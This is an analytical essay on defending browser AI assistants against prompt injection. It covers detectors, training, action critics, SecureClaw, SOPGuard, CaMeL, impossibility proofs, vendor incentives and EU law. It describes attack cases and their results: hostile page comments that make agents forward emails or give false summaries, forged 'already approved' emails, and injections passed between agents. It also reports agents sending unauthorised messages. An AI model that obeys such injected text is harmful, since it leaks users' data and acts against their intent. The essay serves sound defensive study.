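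A purpose-built detector can score well without learning to recognise injections. For example, if most of the hostile pages in its training data come from forums and most of the clean ones from news sites, it can just recognise forums. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues trained their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on matched pairs of pages that have the same topic, layout and harmless instructions, and differ only in whether they contain an injection.

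The detector gives each page a score, f, which should be high for hostile pages. For a hostile page x⁺ and its clean copy x⁻, training minimises

½ [error on x⁺ + error on x⁻] + λ × log(1 + exp(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)))

The first part penalises wrong labels on each page separately, because in use the detector will see a page without the other version. The second part penalises the detector unless the hostile page outscores its clean copy by a comfortable margin. The text detector uses m = 0.5 and λ = 0.75. The logarithm is about 0.97 when both pages get the same score and less than 0.001 when the hostile page scores eight points higher.

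The text detector scores a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and keeps the highest score, so an injection counts equally wherever it appears. Chen and colleagues trained it on 29,500 pairs and tested it on 9,175 others. On HTML, it wrongly flagged 1.35 percent of clean pages, and its accuracy implies that it caught about 98 percent of hostile ones. It did worse on Markdown, wrongly flagging 7.40 percent of clean pages and catching about 94 percent of hostile ones. Screening is cheap because the detector has only 0.8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues put the cost at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading commercial models.

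### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-positive rate of 1.35 percent sounds low, but its effect depends on how many pages are hostile. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 page in 10,000 contains an injection. A million pages would then include 100 hostile ones and 999,900 clean ones, and the detector would produce

100 × 0.98 = 98 true alarms, and

999,900 × 0.0135 ≈ 13,500 false alarms.

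Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. In the test, about 99 in 100 were real, because half the pages were hostile. Someone whose assistant read 100 pages a day would get a false alarm on most days but meet a hostile page only about once every three months.

Raising a detector's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more attacks. With a higher threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flagged 0.83 percent of clean HTML pages, which would still mean 8,300 false alarms per million clean pages. On Markdown, the higher threshold cut the false alarm rate from 7.40 to 0.88 percent, but judging from the published scores, detection fell from about 94 to 84 percent.

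The false-positive rate could also differ in ordinary browsing, since the clean test pages were copies of pages that had attracted injections. Detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar pages. Wang and colleagues tried five other detectors on the posting pages in SOPBench, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WARD missed at most 2 percent of hostile pages but flagged 26 to 47 percent of clean ones. The 2025 version of BrowseSafe's detector missed 41 to 64 percent of hostile pages.

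The effect on the user depends on what happens after the detector flags a page. Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and replaced every flagged page with a notice. The agent then completed 91.21 percent of harmless tasks, down from 97.85 percent. The detector blocked 94.53 percent of the pages with the original injections, but an attacker who could revise the injections still succeeded on 84 percent of tasks, compared with 94 percent without the detector.

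*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a detector that runs alongside Chrome's main model and blocks actions based on content it flags. Another option is to delete the injection and keep the rest of the page. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes DataFilter, a separate model that uses the user's request to decide which text to remove. Such a filter can still miss an injection or remove something the user needed.

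### Training the model to ignore a page's instructions

If a hostile page gets past the detector, the assistant's own model may still ignore the injected instruction. Developers train the model to do this on tasks where some of the material contains instructions from a stranger. Preference optimisation, a common method, compares two responses and makes the better one more likely, in this case the one that completes the user's task and disregards the stranger's instructions. Parker reports that Google has trained Gemini on known attacks.

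This defence adds no delay and never interrupts the user. It also works inside the model that does the task, so it can prevent false summaries as well as harmful actions. But it only makes the model less likely to obey injected instructions, as Nasr and colleagues showed with adaptive attacks.

Training a model to disregard every instruction it reads on a page would make it safer but less useful, because a user may ask an assistant to follow a recipe, set up a program from an online guide or fill in a form according to its notes. A model that does these tasks has to work out which instructions the user meant it to follow. If an attacker has edited the guide, the harmful step may look like the legitimate ones.

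Developers can also change the prompt without retraining the model. In sandwich prompting, the software repeats the user's request after the page's text, so that the model reads the request last. In spotlighting, which Chrome uses, the software marks or encodes the page's text to make its origin clearer. Both are easy to add, but they too depend on the model's learned behaviour, and Nasr and colleagues defeated both.

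### Checks on each proposed action

If the comment still gets the assistant to propose sending the reader's emails to the commenter, the software can check that action before the browser carries it out.

Google announced such a check for Chrome in December 2025. The main model plans the next step using the page's content, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether that step serves the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, not the unfiltered page, so injected text cannot reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the main model plans again, and after repeated failures the user can take over.

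The critic should reject sending emails, because that has nothing to do with whether a mountain path is open. It would have more trouble if the reader had asked the assistant to book a room and the comment steered the booking to the wrong guesthouse, because a booking would fit the request. If the assistant only gives a false answer, the critic has no action to reject. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the main model, which suggests it may sometimes reject a useful step whose purpose is clear only from the page.

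Google says it continuously tests these defences with malicious sites, but Parker gives no attack success rates or task completion figures. Zenity Labs reported taking over Gemini in Chrome in August 2026, eight months after the announcement. It is unclear which defences were active in that demonstration, but they evidently did not prevent the takeover.

Fixed rules can replace the second model's judgement. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which the agent can propose actions but not carry them out. When the agent proposes emailing an invoice, a trusted program assembles the full request, including the recipient and the version of the invoice, and checks it against a policy. The approval applies only to that exact request. A separate program, the only one able to send email, compares the request it receives with the approved one and refuses to send the email if anything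 has changed.

SecureClaw also keeps private documents away from the model, which receives only a reference number and a short summary with long text fields cut off at 512 characters. The trusted program inserts the real document only when it carries out an approved action. A hijacked model therefore cannot leak the full text, but it can leak the summary.

In the AgentDojo tests, attacks on an agent using GPT-4o mini succeeded 31.48 percent of the time without a defence and 0.64 percent with SecureClaw. The agent completed 61 percent of harmless tasks with SecureClaw and 70 percent without it. SecureClaw guarantees that the action carried out is the one the policy approved, provided its trusted programs work correctly. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every approved action is what the user wanted. For example, a policy that allows email to any address would allow email to the commenter.

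### Asking the user

When neither a model nor a rule can decide, the software can leave the decision to the user. Chrome's agent prompts the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, and before it signs in with a saved password. Chrome uses a fixed list to recognise the sensitive sites, so a manipulated model cannot bypass that check. The agent should also stop before a purchase, a payment or a message, but this protection is less firm, since Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause".

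Asking the user to confirm an action stops an attack if the user notices that something is wrong. Users can easily refuse a request to email a stranger, but they will find it harder to notice a wrong account number on a payment to a plausible company. The user also has to stay nearby, which removes part of the benefit of having an agent.

People may also get into the habit of approving requests. Suppose an assistant asks for permission 20 times a day and 1 request in 10,000 results from an attack. The user would typically spend more than a year correctly approving requests before seeing a hostile one. This is the same base-rate problem that detectors have.

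The arithmetic shows why users might stop reading the requests, but not how many do. There is little direct evidence for AI assistants. Parker publishes no approval rates, and Wang and colleagues, whose defence depends on confirmation, did not study users. PointGuard AI found that approval did not reliably stop the PleaseFix attacks, but this does not show that habit was the cause, because an attack may also avoid triggering a request or make a harmful action look routine. Until someone measures the effect of habit, the protection that confirmation offers in theory is best treated as an upper limit.

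### Limits on which sites the assistant can use

All the defences so far depend on a model or a person making the right decision, or on a policy that covers the attack. Developers can also restrict what the assistant can reach. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues for limits in ordinary program code, because for an agent with access to email and bank accounts "even a 1% vulnerability rate represents unacceptable risk". Vardanyan, who founded a browser-agent company, recommends specialised tools instead of agents that can browse anywhere. Firefox's summariser is close to this approach. It receives only the main text of one page, which makes it hard to misuse but also means it cannot do tasks such as booking a room.

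Chrome is designed to keep a general agent within the sites a task needs. If a user asks the agent to add a recipe's ingredients to a shopping basket, it may read the recipe site, and may both read and act on the shop's site. It should have no access to the user's bank. A gatekeeping component that does not see web content decides which sites are relevant. Chrome also restricts the web addresses the model can make up, because an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

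Google's first version tracked only the sites the agent could act on. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing a few weeks later, found that Gemini in Chrome still read frames from other sites. Even the full design would not stop a leak between two sites that a task needs, such as an email account and a public forum.

### SOPGuard

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues introduced in June 2026, tracks where data came from to prevent leaks between sites. They built it into BrowserOS, the open-source browser they used in their tests. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the content with the page's origin. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, it stops and prompts the user.

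Copied text is easy to label, but agents also summarise, combine and calculate. If an agent works out an average from a bank statement, the result appears nowhere on the bank's page but still reveals something about the account. Text therefore has to inherit the labels of everything it derives from:

labels of new text = all the labels of the items used to produce it

To label new text, SOPGuard asks the model which earlier items it used. Labelling the text with every site the agent has visited would be more cautious, but an agent that had opened the bank's page in the morning would then trigger a warning whenever it posted a comment about a mountain path, and the user would soon face the habit problem. Wang and colleagues scored the model's answers by dividing the number of labels its list shared with the correct list by the number of distinct labels in the two lists combined. GPT-5.4 and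 o3 averaged at least 0.955 out of 1, even with data from ten sites.

SOPGuard eliminated violations on SOPBench, which had been common, both with injected instructions and when a harmless request had led the agent to copy private data out of a frame. On three general tests of browser agents, average scores rose or fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. Tasks took 2 to 6 percent longer.

The zero figure for violations excludes transfers that the user approves, so whether SOPGuard would protect real users depends on how carefully they read its warnings. SOPGuard checks only text that the agent writes from one site into another, so it would not stop an agent from deleting the user's emails within the email site.

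Adversarial text can't change how SOPGuard compares labels, because ordinary software does the comparison, but it can mislead the model that supplies some of the labels. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on the labelling raised the violation rate only slightly in their tests, though they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. The guarantee that SOPGuard will ask the user before data crosses between sites therefore holds only if the labels are correct.

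### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents untrusted text from determining which actions the system takes. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, which uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, and only a quarantined model, which cannot use tools, reads the page.

Suppose the reader asks the assistant to find a guesthouse's email address on the travel blog and send the guesthouse some dates. Before the page is opened, the privileged model writes a short program for the whole task. The program reads the page, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the dates there. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

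A comment with instructions for AI assistants to forward the reader's latest emails has no effect on the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never received the comment. The commenter can still try to make the quarantined model return the wrong address. If that works, the program would send the dates there. Only a policy, such as a limit on who may receive private data, could prevent that.

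Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "control-flow integrity" for the guarantee about the plan. The agent can take only the actions the plan allows, in the sequences it allows, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Data from a page can determine which of the plan's existing branches the program follows but cannot add a new one.

The guarantee of a fixed plan helps only to the extent that the plan limits what the agent can do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports two trials, with policy checks turned off, in which the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could use whichever tool the file called for. The plan stayed fixed, but it allowed nearly everything, and the attacks succeeded.

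The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database that one of them read. The coordinating agent correctly handled the text as data, but included a summary of it in its request to the agent responsible for sending messages. That third agent treated the whole request as if it were from its user and emailed private data to the attacker. Across a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with an extended version that sends instructions and data between agents separately.

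### What CaMeL costs

Studies disagree about how many tasks CaMeL can still complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped to design CaMeL, describe the loss in completed tasks as comparatively modest. But *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that in its own runs with policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack while the number of tasks it completed collapsed.

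Differences in model capability may explain part of the disagreement. A model that never sees the data has to plan for everything that might happen, and weaker models do this badly. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the extended version reduced task completion less as models became more capable. CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. In tests with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

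Browsing is harder to plan in advance than the tasks in AgentDojo, where an agent uses a small set of named tools. A browser agent normally checks the screen after each click to decide on the next one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design by having the privileged model write a plan with many branches, such as one for handling a cookie notice. The quarantined model then checks the screen and identifies which branch applies. These plans averaged 40 branches, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo.

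With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, this isolated agent kept 28 percent of the undefended agent's performance with one attempt at each task. It kept 57 percent with five attempts when any success counted, but a real user would need some way to tell which attempt had worked. Most people would probably reject an assistant that failed at more than two-thirds of what it could do before, at least for everyday browsing.

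A misleading page could also make the isolated agent's quarantined model return the wrong case, so that the program followed a legitimate branch at the wrong time. Extra checks did not reliably prevent this. Policies help less here than with email, because the meaning of an instruction to click a point on the screen depends on what is there.

### Why a false summary gets through

SOPGuard and CaMeL can limit which actions an assistant takes and where data goes, but neither can check whether a summary is true. If the reader asks for a summary of the blog, the correct plan is to have the quarantined model read the page and show the reader what it writes. A comment on the page can make the model falsely report that the path is closed without adding an action or moving private data. The assistant still follows the plan, and the reader stays at home because of the false report.

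In an AgentDojo travel task, an agent protected by CaMeL quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the test counted this as a successful attack because the quotation contained the attacker's text. But a user may want a review quoted. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that several systems had trouble with the same few cases, and treats them as "the semantic limit of information-flow defences". Of the defences described here, only detectors and training can reduce false summaries, and neither offers a guarantee.

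### The defences against three kinds of fault

The attacks on extensions described earlier exploited three faults: a page persuaded the model (BioShocking), the software trusted the wrong sender (ShadowPrompt), or another extension altered the input (BragJack). Nearly all the measurements above concern persuasion. The table's entries for the other two faults follow from how each defence works and assume that the defence sits between the model and the browser.

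| Defence | A page persuades the model | The software trusts the wrong sender | Another extension alters the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page detector | Stops most known injections but fewer revised ones | No help if it checks only pages | May catch altered page text, but not commands sent directly to the assistant |
| Instruction training | Makes success less likely | Little help, because the prompt appears to come from the user | Little help if the altered text appears to come from the user |
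| Second model that checks actions | Stops actions that do not fit the user's request | Little help if it takes the stranger's prompt as the user's goal | No help if commands bypass it |
| Fixed policy on actions | Stops actions that the policy forbids | Stops the same actions | No help if commands bypass it |
| User confirmation | Stops actions that the user notices and refuses | Stops the same actions | No help if the other extension can avoid the request or answer it |
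| Limits on sites | Keep the agent away from unrelated sites | Little help if the stranger's prompt determines which sites are relevant | No help if commands bypass them |
| SOPGuard | Asks before data crosses between sites, if the labels are right | Asks in the same cases | No help if commands bypass it |
| CaMeL | Stops actions outside the plan, but not false content | Little help beyond its policies, because it plans what the stranger asked for | Protects the plan from altered pages, but not from an altered request |

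## Why the problem persists in consumer products

None of these defences stops every attack. Some researchers argue that none ever will, because of how language models work. The conditions in which companies sell browser assistants also make attacks harder to stop.

### Arguments that no defence can be complete

Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography. Even the encryption that protects everyday web traffic is secure only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. But cryptographers can state these assumptions, whereas developers of AI defences mostly adopt whatever appears to work. Formal verification, which proves that software behaves as specified, is so expensive that engineers use it mainly where regulators demand it. Vassilev and colleagues think it needs more research before it can handle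 today's large models.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) shows that, within its mathematical framework, if a model has any chance of behaving in a certain way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour, and longer prompts can make it more likely. This condition is easy to meet, because a language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. Even if training made a model obey strangers only rarely, some text would therefore still make it obey. But the theorem shows only that such prompts exist, not how hard they are to find. It also applies only to what the model writes, which can't cause an email to be sent if the assistant has no means of sending one.

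Other results set limits on particular defences. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered a program that checks a model's output for forbidden content. They assumed that the model can disguise its output with any reversible code the user asks for, and that the checker has no information about which code the user chose. Any harmless-looking text could then be forbidden text in disguise. A checker that treats disguised content like the original must therefore either allow every output or block every output.

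The theorem covers only recipients who know how to decode the output. A false summary has to be readable to deceive anyone, so the theorem doesn't rule out detecting one. The theorem matters more for stolen data, because the attacker receives the data and can decode it, so a program that searches outgoing text for account numbers can't be guaranteed to catch them all. SOPGuard avoids this limit by tracking where text came from rather than recognising its content.

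*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reports a similar limit for filters on a model's input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, developers can build models that no efficient filter can protect from hostile prompts. The result doesn't show that the models in today's browsers are among them.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, deal with prompt injection directly. They ask how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal numbers, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

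½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the numbers for the two kinds of text differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With a TV of 0.98, even the best method would be wrong 1 percent of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that a model that processes instructions and data together can't guarantee perfect protection.

The conclusion depends on the two sets of numbers overlapping. They clearly overlap for single words, since "the" starts with the same numbers wherever it comes from. Pant and colleagues assume they also overlap in the later layers, where the model has combined each word with its context. That assumption is plausible because the probes by Ye and colleagues often registered text inside tool markers as the user's.

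The proof also defines perfection very strictly. The model's decisions must have exactly the same probabilities however a stranger encodes the same content. A model that refused a request 99.99 percent of the time in one encoding and 99.98 percent in another would fail, although an attacker would gain almost nothing from the difference. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee from the model alone, but doesn't show how often attacks would succeed. It also doesn't apply if separate software decides which actions to allow.

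### Claims that an assistant cannot check

Even a model that always distinguished instructions from data could be misled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can corrupt the details of an agent's action even when the agent follows no outside instructions. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) base an impossibility argument on an agent's inability to verify some claims.

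Suppose the reader of the travel blog asks an assistant to book the guesthouse, and a page states that the guesthouse now takes payments through a different company. If this is true, the assistant should pay that company. If an attacker wrote it, the assistant should not. The assistant sees the same words in both cases, so if it can't check them, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both. Therefore

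chance of paying the attacker + chance of refusing the real guesthouse = p + (1 − p) = 1

A more cautious assistant pays attackers less often, but it also more often refuses to pay honest guesthouses. Under any policy, at least one of these errors has a probability of 50% or more.

The theorem applies only when an honest situation and an attack look identical to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't prove such pairs exist in every product. If the assistant could confirm the new payment company with a trusted source, it could tell the two cases apart. They predict, but do not prove, that this kind of ambiguity will become more common as agents work more independently.

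Their experiments suggest that current models are easily misled by false claims of permission. They asked an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do tasks that did not involve sending anything, while an attacking model wrote emails implying that the user had already approved a reply. The attacking model could revise its emails over three series of up to 15 attempts per scenario. It got the assistant to send an email in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for emails that had not been revised this way. The assistant was instructed to send appropriate emails without asking the user first, which made the attack easier.

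Two detectors could hardly distinguish emails that made such claims from nearly identical ones that did not, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They received only the emails, so they had no way to check what the user had allowed. Training against injections did not help either. When the user had not authorised a reply, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0 percent of the emails with false claims, and a version trained to resist injections replied to 88.2 percent.

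### The conditions of consumer use

An attacker can install a consumer assistant and practise on it in private, but the developer can practise too, with better information. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the browser agent in Atlas. The model could test an attack in a simulation and revise it after reading the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one attack it found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks the model had found. This narrows the attacker's advantage but doesn't remove it, because an attacker needs only one serious weakness that the developer missed.

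A successful attack can work on many users. Suppose an attack costs $1,000 to develop and works on 1 assistant in 100. If 10,000 assistants read a page containing it, the attacker recovers the cost by making $10 from each victim. The same text may also work on rival products. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried their most effective emails unchanged on other models, the emails succeeded 63.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro.

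The assistant also has to read whatever its user opens. OpenAI calls the range of places where an agent may encounter hostile instructions "effectively unbounded", since it includes emails, shared documents, calendar invitations and forums as well as web pages. A developer could restrict the assistant to known sites, but many people install one so they can use it on any site.

Every check adds delay and cost. At the prices Chen and colleagues give, screening 100 pages a day would cost about $7 a year per user with their small detector, but about $700 to $6,600 with a leading commercial model, which few people would pay for a browser assistant. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI says it expects a "maximally intelligent" main model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but that using one is not always feasible or cost-effective.

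Finally, consumer products leave some security work to untrained users. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. Specific instructions seem to help. In another test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, one email thread contained both a task the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not authorised. GPT-5.4 sent the unauthorised message in 34 percent of scenarios, but never when the user had said that outside messages needed approval. The same instruction cut GPT-5.2's rate from 65 to 12 percent. But few people will think to write such rules, and an agent that stays logged out can't handle their email.

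David C recommends recording a model's inputs, outputs and actions, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may give a warning. A household has nobody to read those records. The vendor could read them instead, but would then have a detailed account of its customers' private browsing.

A company that gives the same model to its own staff can change most of these conditions. It can restrict the agent to approved sites, give it accounts with few permissions, pay for slower checks and have security staff read the logs. It can also keep its exact setup secret, so outsiders have to practise their attacks on a slightly different one. But it can't change how the model processes text, and its staff still receive emails and documents from strangers.

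### Whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Two weeks earlier, David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had similarly described it as a lasting risk that organisations have to manage, and said that those that can't tolerate it may need to do without a language model. He also warned of a repeat of SQL injection, which developers brought under control only after a decade of break-ins.

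By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on limiting the damage from a manipulated agent. It compared the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. One such safeguard in ChatGPT, Safe Url, is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

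Others hold that strict limits on access can remove whole classes of harm. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved in November that a similar rule works for one kind of agent, and checked the proof by computer. As in CaMeL, the agent's plan is fixed in advance. When the agent first reads untrusted content, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use. An attacker who sees the agent's messages then can't use an injection to learn anything private that the agent's normal work would not have revealed.

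If the monitor withdraws the tools even slightly after the first untrusted page, an injected instruction can take effect during the delay. Dongol also assumes that each injection triggers a single action and that the model doesn't use private data to decide when to obey. The proof doesn't cover agents that choose each action as they go, which is how browser agents normally work, or attacks that do damage without leaking data. The rule would also stop an assistant that has read the travel blog from emailing the guesthouse. Limiting access can therefore solve part of the problem, but it makes the product much less capable. The University of Washington similarly reports no clear way to fix the faults Roesner and Kohlbrenner found without reducing what the browsers can do.

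Attack success rates are falling, which could make the risk tolerable, as with spam and fraud, but the attacks that matter most in a browser still succeed too often to ignore. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results that OpenAI published in August. One type of attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks made directly in the chat succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time, while instructions hidden in material that the agent read, the main concern in a browser, succeeded 3.77 percent of the time on average. Researchers also keep finding new methods. In July, four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and Claude for Chrome was among the targets, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*.

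The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. The comparison at least leaves out that people tolerate spam and card fraud partly because the harm is often small or reversible. A spam message that gets through a filter usually wastes a few seconds, and banks refund many fraudulent card payments, but an agent that has sent someone's private email to a stranger can't get it back. An attack success rate of a few percent may be acceptable for a tool that only writes summaries, but not for an agent with access to a bank account.

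### Who bears the loss

The user usually suffers the loss from an attack, but the vendor decides how cautious the assistant will be. Suppose an assistant has to decide whether to act on claims it can't check. Acting is worth B to the user if the claim is honest and costs the user L if it is hostile. If a share q of the claims are hostile, acting pays on average when

(1 − q) × B > q × L

If the benefit B is $5 and the loss L is $1,000, the user is better off letting the assistant act only when fewer than about 1 claim in 200 is hostile. A vendor that counted the full benefit but only $100 of the loss would let the assistant act until about 1 claim in 21 was hostile. These figures are invented, but they show why a vendor may choose a riskier setting than its customers would want, even if it knows the risk precisely.

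Competition pushes vendors the same way. Roesner told the University of Washington that companies are releasing these browsers "because they're under competitive pressure". Customers may not be pushing back very hard. A poll published with *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) asked about the biggest concern with AI acting in apps. Of 890 votes, 15 percent went to security, compared with 42 percent for privacy and 36 percent for reliability. This is weak evidence, because the voters were readers of a technology site who chose to take part, and security and privacy overlap.

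Vendors also seem to treat a manipulated model less seriously than a software bug. All five companies affected by BragJack rewarded its discoverer, but of the six affected by BioShocking, only OpenAI fixed the problem, Horne reports. Perplexity paid $7,000 for the BragJack report and closed the BioShocking report without a fix, although both showed an attacker misusing its Comet browser.

Two cases don't establish a general pattern, but vendors have a practical reason to treat the reports differently. When an adversarial input manipulates a model, there is no faulty line of code to replace. A vendor can also argue that such a report is one more example of a known weakness. A vendor may therefore leave a fault open because it is hard to fix, even when it would harm the user as much as a coding error would.

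### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is unusual in naming adversarial inputs. It requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", as well as against data poisoning. Under the Act as passed, systems for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring must comply from 2 August 2026, and AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

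The postponement makes little difference to browser assistants, because a general assistant that summarises pages or books rooms is not normally a high-risk system. It could become one if a company adapts it for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, and that company may then take on the legal duties of its maker. The Act separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack and protect them, but this duty concerns large-scale risks, not the theft of one person's emails.

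The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, is more relevant because it covers most commercial software sold or supplied in the EU, including browsers and extensions. It also covers a company's server if the product needs that server to work, as most AI extensions do. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe security incident. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

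The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include a model's tendency to follow instructions in untrusted text. But vendors must report a vulnerability only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Demonstrations such as BioShocking don't meet that condition, and a vendor may never learn that a comment on a travel blog changed a user's summary. The Act may therefore lead to few reports of prompt injection, even if attacks are common.

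The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where their risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. If OpenAI and David C are right that prompt injection will never go away completely, every browser agent has such a vulnerability. The requirement could keep these agents off the market if read literally, though a looser reading would let vendors treat the vulnerability as an accepted risk.

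The EU's new Product Liability Directive may shift some losses to vendors. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets people claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so someone whose AI agent paid a thief would have to rely on other laws to recover the money.
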